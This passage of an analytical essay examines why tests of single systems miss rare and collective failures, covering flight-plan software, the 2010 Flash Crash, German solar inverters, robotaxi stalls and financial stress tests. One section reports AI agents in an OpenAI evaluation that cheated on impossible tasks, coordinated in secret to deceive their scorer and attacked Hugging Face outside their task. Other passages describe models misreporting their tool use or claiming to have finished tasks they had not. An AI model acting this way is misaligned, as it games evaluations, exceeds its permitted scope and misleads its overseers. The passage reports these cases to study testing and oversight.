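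A single well-chosen flight plan would have been enough to reveal the fault, however. NATS's design document covered duplicate waypoint names, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left the necessary logic out of the code. The review panel expected the supplier to have tested that part of the specification and NATS to have checked it. NATS replied that the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict, and that its document had not made each step of the logic a formal requirement. The panel's argument is stronger, because testers could have checked the documented rule with an invented plan that repeated a waypoint name, without foreseeing the Los Angeles flight.

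The 15 million plans are also weaker evidence than they appear, because only those processed after a 2021 rewrite were evidence about the version that failed. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 software would have handled the plan. A separate check would have detected that the result made no sense and sent the plan to staff, while the system continued processing the others. Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the software in 2021 for a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked that check. The Civil Aviation Authority had not audited the rewrite because it thought the change was unlikely to create significant safety risks.

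The backup failed too, in a common-cause failure, because it ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. Because of the cost, NATS uses different software for its backups only in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar. Even separately written software may not fully solve the problem, since Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that programs written by different teams fail independently.

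The panel also thought that the system should have been able to set aside a troublesome flight plan. NATS answered that the software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many. If the software could have isolated the plan, only one flight would have needed manual handling, and the rarity of the fault would have been reassuring. For a fault like this, limiting the consequences may be easier than finding the fault in advance, which supports the critics who prefer controls on the running system.

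### Extrapolating from near misses

A conventional test of an AI model records only whether each answer was acceptable, so a model that nearly failed many times gets the same score as one that never fails. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to use the near misses. They measured each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a query today may give a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt.

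A few queries usually account for most of the risk, and the worst query in a set tends to be riskier when the set is larger. The method estimates how quickly that risk grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 10^−8 probability of eliciting the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^−4 probability. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of 10^−1, or about one in ten.

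The method gives each query a score of −log(−log *p*), where *p* is now the query's elicitation probability. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. The chance of at least one bad answer in *n* queries is then 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query.

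To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, as were 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000. Some of the misses must have been very large, because the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse, with an average factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

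Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a computer can calculate without sampling thousands of answers. In a smaller experiment that did sample whole answers, forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. That assumption can fail when attackers adapt to the model or ordinary users find new uses for it. The experiments extended forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude, but a forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones must cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they could not check it at that scale.

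The method would not have helped NATS either. Its software either stopped on a given flight plan or did not, so every plan had an elicitation probability of zero or one. A plan that met five of the six conditions went through normally, without any warning. Littlewood and Strigini had pointed out in 1993 that software usually fails because of particular combinations of events, not because some measurable stress has grown too high.

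### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make the test larger and more like real use. In a deployment simulation, developers take recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message and let the unreleased model write the next answer. Automatic graders count how often the answers show each kind of misbehaviour, and the developers use that share to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is released, they run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

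Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied this method to four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using tools. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

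The best-known result covers 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16. The wider comparison is more relevant to a release decision, because a developer learns which rates have changed a lot only after release.

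The researchers had also registered a hypothesis that the simulation would beat a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The results for GPT-5.4 did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. Many rates had barely changed, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. In the 11 categories where rates had changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation had the smaller error in 8. The team made the forecasts in this comparison after GPT-5.4 was released, because it had improved its method in the meantime, but nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes.

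The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the environment. That is encouraging, but a developer cannot know in advance which category's forecast will be far off.

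Replays seem to make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate its experiments can measure at about one in 200,000 messages. Sample size sets this limit, since three of the four releases contributed about 200,000 conversations each. A fault at that rate would appear once on average in such a sample, but 37% of samples that size would not contain it at all. The same fault would occur 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily.

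Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had 700,000 conversations and assumed that their automatic audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They could therefore rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, compared with about 1 in 230,000 under the rule of three alone. In retrospect, the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

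A larger or better-chosen sample would lower these limits. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias. For example, the medical chatbot confuses two drug names once in ten million answers. If one answer in 1,000 mentions either drug, the error rate among those answers is 1 in 10,000. Testing 30,000 of them would give a 95% chance of finding the fault, compared with 30 million answers chosen at random. But testers would have to suspect a problem with drug names before they knew to sample those answers.

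Past conversations also cannot contain uses that a new model makes possible. The main study left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools, using 120,000 records of its own employees' work with a programming agent. With enough background information, the imitation became so realistic that another model could no longer tell it from the original. Replaying one response at a time still does not show how other systems would react to that response.

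### Testing with public conversations

Regulators and outside researchers rarely have access to users' private conversations with a developer's models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models respond to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behavior with those in real use.

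In the main study's version of the comparison, estimates from the old public conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, against 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The public-data estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outside tester could therefore detect a large deterioration without private data, but could not reliably detect small differences.

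Forecasts from the public data were much less accurate for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have completed a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. A regulator that relied on them would get less accurate forecasts for systems that can act on their own than for ordinary chat.

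### Which rates a test can measure

The table gives approximate limits for AI models, assuming that graders can recognise the failure and that future use resembles the test.

| Failure rate | What a test before full release can do |
|---|---|
| Above 3 in 10,000 | An ordinary test of 10,000 cases will probably reveal it |
| Down to about 1 in 200,000 | Replayed conversations can estimate it, usually within a factor of a few but sometimes much less accurately |
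| About 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 3 million | Larger replays, targeted samples or a staged release can reveal it |
| Rarer than 1 in 3 million | Random testing is likely to miss it unless the sample is very large; testers usually have to know where to look |

The third row includes staged release because running a system for one day on 1% of a billion daily uses gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 3.3 million uses. But real users bear the consequences of any failure during a staged release. Extrapolation from near misses may reveal rarer failures than any of these methods, but nobody has shown that it works at the scale of a large public service.

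A failure rate of up to one in a few million may be good enough for translation errors, but it is far too high for a failure that could kill hundreds of people. No test of the whole system can currently establish a low enough rate for such a failure, so developers need other grounds for confidence, such as a simpler design, tests of each written requirement, or restrictions that contain the damage.

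AI laws mostly let developers decide how many cases to test. Even under the EU AI Act's testing duty, a provider could set a threshold of one failure in a million, run 10,000 cases, and have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures when the true rate was ten times the threshold. If providers had to publish the number of independent trials along with the result, anyone could estimate how many failures a day were still possible after a test with no failures, by dividing three by the number of trials and multiplying by the expected daily uses.

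## Can tests of single systems reveal failures between systems?

A test of a single system cannot reveal a failure that requires a second system, however large the sample. Critics of required testing argue that a system can fail even when every part of it passes its own test, because the failure depends on how many parts there are and how they react to one another.

### From parts to wholes

Sometimes small effects add up. Suppose *N* systems each draw *a* from a shared reserve *R*. The reserve runs out once *Na* exceeds *R*. One AI assistant that phones a dentist to ask for an earlier appointment causes no trouble, but 400 assistants that phone within a minute of a cancellation will block the line for a patient in pain. A test of one assistant can measure *a* precisely but provides no information about *N*.

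Systems can also respond to one another. If each action provokes *g* further actions on average, one initial action leads to 1 + *g* + *g*² + … actions in total, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) when *g* is below 1. The total is 2 when *g* is 0.5 and 10 when *g* is 0.9. When *g* is above 1, the chain tends to grow until something outside it intervenes. The value of *g* often rises as more systems connect, but it is zero in a test of one system because no other system is there to respond.

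Still, engineers constantly build reliable machines from parts that they tested separately. This works when they know the heaviest load or strangest input that each part will receive from the others, and test the part up to that limit. In the formal version, called assume-guarantee reasoning, computer scientists prove that each part behaves well as long as its inputs stay within stated limits, and that its outputs stay within the limits the other parts rely on. Separate tests fall short when nobody knows the limits, or when the limits depend on a number that keeps growing.

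### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost 573 points in five minutes. By 2:47 p.m. it was 9.16% below the previous day's close, too small a fall to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, as Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told senators. The index soon recovered much of the loss and closed 348 points down.

The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC published the official account that autumn. It starts with a large investor who wanted to protect an existing holding of shares by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index. The investor used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) quotes the official report as saying that the algorithm did so "without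 regard to price or time".

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought many of these contracts at first. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began to sell as well. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the futures fell about 3%. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which pushed share prices down too.

With few other buyers left, the fast traders mostly traded with one another. In the roughly 15 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the report passages quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This high volume caused an algorithm that responded only to volume to sell faster just as real buyers were disappearing.

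In a simplified model of this feedback, everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *k* times in the following minute. If the algorithm sells *s* contracts in one minute, it will sell 0.09 × (10,000 + *ks*) in the next.

| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | Rate that selling approaches, per minute | Minutes to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
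| 0 (recorded volume, which does not react) | 900 | 83 |
| 5 | 1,640 | 47 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 16 |
| 12 | No limit | 11 |

Selling has no upper limit once *k* exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11. Real traders would soon run out of money or patience, but a steep fall in price takes only a few minutes.

US regulators did not propose testing standards for such algorithms until 2015, but the algorithm would have passed a test that replayed an earlier day's trading. The recorded volume would not have reacted to the algorithm, as in the table's first row, so it would have sold a steady 9% of volume, as its designers intended.

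However, someone who only read the design might have asked why it ignored price. According to the official report, the same investor had sold a similar quantity earlier that year using both manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time, and that sale took more than five hours. A simple price limit could have stopped the selling without any knowledge of other traders. It would have removed one trigger, but the market would still have tended to react badly to any equally large and hurried seller.

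Many firms' systems also stopped trading when prices moved past internal safety thresholds, as WatersTechnology reports. Each firm had good reason to pause until it understood what was happening, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no buyers or sellers, and a few trades went through at a cent or at $100,000. A test of one firm's threshold would have shown it working correctly. By contrast, the futures exchange's own five-second pause, at 2:45:28, interrupted the rapid resale and gave buyers time to return. The futures price then recovered, although many individual shares traded at absurd prices for several more minutes.

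### Disagreement about the cause

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the algorithm traded, disputed the official account and argued that the futures market had been a moderating influence. At the height of the crash, the price range of the largest fund tracking the same index was up to five times as wide as that of the futures. CME took this as a sign that the futures had more buyers than the fund. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it acknowledged that nobody could compare the two markets' depth directly.

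In 2015, prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year, but how much those orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined trading records from the futures market and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, and that these firms traded on 6 May in the same way as on the three days before. If so, a test based on the earlier days would have predicted each firm's behaviour on 6 May quite accurately. It would still have given no warning of the crash, because the firms faced different selling that day.

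The dispute over what started the crash makes little difference to the argument about parts and wholes. A large seller, a manipulator or general nervousness could each have started it, but in every account the fall became so deep because of the way many other traders responded.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

The Flash Crash involved rival firms with different programs. In Germany, a similar danger came from hundreds of thousands of devices that all followed the same official rule.

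European power grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generators supply more electricity than people use, and falls when they supply less. Under requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006, solar panels and other generators on Germany's low-voltage network had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule makes sense for a single rooftop, because the panel stops adding power when the grid already has too much.

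The inverter, which converts a panel's output for the grid, carries out the switch-off. A conformance test checked whether the inverter followed the connection rules, and under those rules switching off at 50.2 hertz was correct. According to *The German 50.2 Hz problem* by DNV, a company that tests and certifies power equipment, the technical rules already covered many requirements for single devices but did not account for all the inverters switching off at the same moment. DNV says nobody could have found this problem by examining one inverter.

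The danger depended on the total capacity that could be lost at once. The European grid could withstand a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts (GW). FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a summary from the German body that writes network standards, counted about 315,000 solar installations that needed changing, with a combined capacity of about 9 GW, or an average of 29 kilowatts each. The following totals assume that all of them produce at full power.

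| Installations that switch off | Power lost | Share of the 3 GW reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 kilowatts | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 29 megawatts | 1% |
| 105,000 | 3 GW | 100% |
| 315,000 | 9 GW | 300% |

The rule became dangerous at about 105,000 installations. Germany had about 2 GW of solar power of all kinds at the end of 2005 and more than 10 GW four years later, so it probably passed this point around 2009. Nobody had changed the setting, so the same model of inverter would have got the same test result in 2006, when it was harmless, and in 2010, when it was part of a serious threat.

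In the worst case, the grid would have lost about 9 GW according to BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry, or up to 14 GW according to Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys. Either loss would have been several times the reserve and would have turned a surplus of electricity into a severe shortage within moments, possibly followed by a blackout. DNV also describes a "yo-yo effect". If the frequency returned to normal and all the inverters reconnected together, they could push it above 50.2 hertz and switch off again.

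Grid frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a disturbance across Europe in 2006. Both happened at night, when solar panels produce nothing, and Germany still had few panels. An engineer relying on experience could have cited two real emergencies in which solar power caused no trouble.

Germany found the problem before it caused a blackout. Grid operators, the solar industry and the authorities began working on it together in 2010, and a study they commissioned confirmed the danger in 2011. This is good evidence that people can detect failures between systems in advance if they examine the whole. DNV argues that its preferred method, connecting real equipment to a simulated grid, would have revealed the problem earlier. That is true only if the testers had simulated enough inverters, and in 2005 few people would have thought to simulate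 300,000. Multiplying the number of inverters by their average output would have been enough to reveal the problem, but somebody would have had to repeat the calculation as the number grew.

### The cost of changing the rule

The repair was slow because the devices were spread across the country and most had no remote connection, so electricians usually had to visit. FNN estimated that changing the solar installations would cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 each. It thought electricians could change 8,500 to 11,000 a month, so the work would take about three years. Döring gives a higher count of 400,000 installations but the same upper cost estimate. Electricity customers paid through network charges and the renewable energy levy.

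A government ordinance of July 2012 set a final deadline of the end of 2014. About 90,000 medium-sized installations should have been ready by May 2014, but pv magazine (2014) reported delays because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to cooperate. The trade publication pv Europe reports that the programme eventually covered all the older installations above ten kilowatts.

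New inverters now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Many older ones still switch off abruptly, but at different frequencies. If 9 GW were divided evenly among ten settings, each step would remove 0.9 GW, well within the reserve. The repair worked by making the inverters less alike and didn't require any single inverter to become more reliable.

The study also described the same mistake at low frequencies. According to BMWi, wind farms, small hydroelectric plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, when the grid is already short of power. The government ordered changes to about 21,000 facilities. As with the solar panels, each generator was following its settings, and the risk of a common-cause failure came from how many generators shared them.

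### Driverless cars that asked for help together

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had a similar failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. It happened even though a company that owns its whole fleet should be able to count its vehicles more easily than Germany could count rooftops.

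Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and, when uncertain, to ask a remote employee to confirm that they could go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But many asked for confirmation at about the same time, and the requests piled up. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller power cuts.

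In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable difficulty. Their requests surged at about 5 p.m., and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later. The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car, although some had ordinary causes such as traffic. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

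SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, states that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. It also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that at least three got in the way of emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The overload had spread from the cars' requests to Waymo's emergency hotline. Dispatchers called it 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

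Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot calculate when its service becomes overloaded. In a made-up example, suppose 20 operators each answer two requests a minute, and each car drives for five minutes after an answer before it needs another. A hundred cars send about 20 requests a minute, half of what the operators can handle, so waits are short. The operators can keep up with at most 200 cars. With 800 cars, they still answer only 40 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 20 minutes and stands still for 15 of them.

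The procedure would work well in a test with one car, or even a hundred. The stationary cars also added to the congestion, and pictures from that day show some of them blocking others. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, Stanford University's centre for internet law, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the operator treats each car as independent.

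This failure would have been much easier to find in advance than the Flash Crash. Waymo could have tested for it by sending its operators several hundred simulated requests at once, without putting any cars on the road. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Because the cars themselves mostly worked, a regulator that tested only them could have missed the problem.

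Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now also send instructions to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark intersections need not ask for help. In its filing, however, Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issue that needed new rules. It also opposed requiring companies to submit a new 30-day statement of road experience whenever they materially expand where or how their cars operate, arguing that established companies already have that experience. The power cut is a good counterexample, because Waymo misjudged a large outage by relying on its experience with smaller ones.

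### Fleet failures in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from another fleet, Baidu's Apollo Go, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China, according to a police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on major ring roads, where drivers behind ran into them. One passenger was stranded on an elevated road for almost two hours.

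凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) attributes the standstill to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule that made each car stop where it was. This explanation is consistent with what customer service told one passenger, but Baidu had not published the cause when the service partly resumed in Wuhan's outer districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

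If the explanation is right, the case resembles the German inverters more than the San Francisco queue. Stopping is reasonable when one car loses its connection, but when a hundred cars lose the same connection and stop together, the safety rule creates the hazard. A test that disconnected one car would have shown a controlled stop, and testers would probably have recorded a success. A proposed Chinese national standard, whose drafters completed it in June, would sensibly require a car to use its own equipment to handle a lost connection instead of relying on remote help.

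*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. By August the company operated in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. Not all of these are failures at scale. One car caught fire on 4 July after driving over a lit firework, which could happen to a company with a single vehicle. A car that runs out of charge is a minor nuisance by itself, but several doing so on the same crowded evening cause a public problem.

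### The agents that were meant to be isolated

Cars respond to each other only through traffic, and inverters only through the grid. AI agents can also make plans together. In July 2026, a group of agents at OpenAI planned together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best public account. Two of its authors work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper describes an evaluation in which OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent from the others. Mistakes in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and many agents given an impossible task looked for a way to cheat.

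While doing so, some of them discovered traces of other agents and found a way to exchange messages. On 8 July, one agent set up what became the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Their main joint project was to deceive the program that scored their work. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, because the agents hoped to learn there how the scoring worked. About 700 joined in. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

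The group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, and this is the finding most relevant to single-system tests. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success but gave the others useful information. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Neither behaviour could occur in a test of a single agent, because the agent would have no one to sacrifice its score for and no one to delegate to.

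This finding is a judgement, because nobody ran the same tasks with truly isolated agents and compared the outcomes. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, had about 1,300 full transcripts and all the messages from the main board, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The number of participants is much more certain than the claim about what one agent could have done.

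The number of agents also mattered because only a few started message boards. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a working board. A trial with 100 agents would have a 1% chance of including such an agent, and a trial with 30,000 would have a 95% chance. Other agents must then find the board and answer, so a small trial could miss the failure even if it included an agent that set one up.

A test of one agent could still have given a partial warning by showing that a model given an impossible task tends to look for a way to cheat. This tendency is a fault in the model and is visible in a small sample. If OpenAI had removed it, or the impossible tasks, the agents would have had little reason to organise. But the test could not have shown that hundreds of agents would join an attack on another company.

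The incident also happened during testing, before any duty tied to a model's release applied to those runs. California later sued OpenAI over the attack, but a rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented it, because the damage came from a test OpenAI was already running. To observe how thousands of agents interact, testers must run thousands of agents, and the barriers around the test must withstand everything the agents can do together, which nobody has measured yet. A large test therefore needs the same run-time limits as a system in public use.

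### Knowing how many others there are

In most of these cases, someone examining a single system could have found the feature that later caused trouble. The selling algorithm had no price limit, the inverter had a fixed cut-off, and the car depended on remote help. None of these features looks alarming in one copy, and engineers would waste much effort if they treated every such feature as a defect. To identify the dangerous ones, they need an estimate of how many systems will share the feature and act on it at the same time.

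Developers could therefore make a small addition to tests of single systems by stating the largest number of copies for which a pass is valid, and testing again before exceeding it. In the invented example, Waymo's procedure would have passed for up to 200 cars, and the company would have had to hire operators or change the procedure before sending out the 201st. A limit of 100,000 installations would have made German officials reconsider the inverter rule several years before the retrofit. ESMA's list of changes that may call for a new test does not include growth in the number of similar algorithms, and the American state laws on AI also leave it out.

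Waymo and OpenAI could have applied such a rule easily, because each controlled all the systems involved. Germany's grid operators could at least count the inverters. In the futures market of 2010, no firm knew how many other programs were running or how they would react to falling prices, and competitors had good reason to keep that secret. A developer whose AI agents deal mainly with other companies' agents is in the same position.

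## Can many systems be tested together?

Supporters of required testing reply that a system-wide test can also examine how systems interact, because a regulator can question all the firms at once, even if rival firms hide their systems from one another. Regulators have tried this using firms' written answers, and researchers have tried it using trading programs and AI agents.

### The Bank of England's exercise

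In an ordinary stress test, a bank calculates whether it could survive a crisis on its own. If it plans to raise cash by selling bonds, nobody has to ask who would buy them or how many other firms plan to do the same. The Bank of England launched an exercise to answer such questions in June 2023. It published the results 17 months later and described the exercise as the first of its kind in the world (Bank of England, 2024).

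About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, which guarantee trades between other firms. The Bank gave them a hypothetical crisis that began with a sudden geopolitical shock and lasted ten working days. In the scenario, yields on UK government bonds rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a medium-sized hedge fund failed.

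In the first round, firms worked out how the crisis would affect them and told the Bank what they would buy, sell and borrow. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to allow for firms outside the exercise, and looked for plans that could not all succeed. It then made the scenario worse to reflect the answers, with corporate bonds losing more value and loans becoming harder to get. In the second round, firms said how they would respond to the new conditions.

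The most useful findings were about plans that depended on other firms. Many funds raise cash quickly through "repo", a short-term loan secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers counted extra repo as an option for urgent needs. But the banks' answers suggested that over a third of these managers had at least one fund that no participating bank would have lent more to. A manager could not have discovered this by testing the fund more thoroughly, because the banks decide whether to lend.

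Corporate bonds had a similar problem. Pension schemes, insurers and others wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of them, but banks were willing to hold only around £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Other buyers would have arrived too slowly to prevent a rapid fall in prices. Each sale was a sensible way for one firm to raise cash or reduce its risk.

Two rounds can measure only the start of a chain reaction. If each action provokes *g* further actions, two rounds capture 1 + *g* actions out of a total of 1/(1 − *g*). That is 75% of the total when *g* is 0.5 but 19% when *g* is 0.9. The Bank found no evidence that falling corporate bond prices would set off large further sales, so two rounds were probably enough for that market. Testing for a flash crash, in which traders react to one another many times within minutes, would take many more rounds.

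The exercise was not designed for such a crash. Firms described what they expected to do over days, and the Bank left out much of the detail of markets where some firms trade at extremely high frequency. The sample was weighted towards large firms, and the two-week period was too short to include heavy losses on banks' loans. The Bank also warned that bank staff might be more cautious in a real crisis than their answers implied.

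The results also became outdated quickly. In the scenario, the government bond market absorbed about £4.7 billion of sales by funds and other non-banks. That was partly because hedge funds were lending more through repo in that market than they were borrowing in October 2023. A year later, they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock, together with a 10% cut in banks' repo lending to hedge funds, could now cause up to £5 billion of extra sales, enough to use up the amount banks were willing to buy.

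A second exercise, launched in December 2025, covers private markets, where investors buy companies and lend to them outside the stock exchange. Participants include Apollo, Blackstone and KKR, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Private markets giants to contribute to BoE stress test* (2025). The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a five-year global recession, which is even further from the timescale of automated trading.

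In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests closer to that timescale, covering market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that its wider stress testing would take account of AI scenarios. She added that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when they might all buy or sell together. By October the Bank was considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for its third system-wide exercise but had not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

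The simulation work includes Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in artificial markets. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought firms still made limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. Only 2% of firms in an October survey had deployed agents with broad autonomy. The committee warned that agents could drain deposits or unsettle markets even if each one worked as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will also add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 test of firms' operational resilience, but that test concerns cyberattacks and disrupted services.

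### How far a simulated market can be trusted

In a simulated market, each trader is a small program with its own rule, and a formula turns their combined orders into a price. Researchers adjust the market's settings until the simulated prices resemble real ones, for example in how much they move on a normal day. They can then add new traders or new rules and run the same hour hundreds of times.

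Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a fairly simple market with one stock worth $100 a share. "Value traders" try to buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price falls below $100. A steady seller therefore pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells. Selling 200 shares a second should lower the price by 200/80, or $2.50, and the simulated price did fall by 2.6%. Selling 733 shares a second caused a 9.2% fall, about as deep as the crash of May 2010, and the price recovered within minutes.

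The simulated crash matches the 2010 crash in size and shape, but Wang and Saxena chose the size of the sale to resemble 2010. Different settings could have produced the same fall, as this invented comparison illustrates.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
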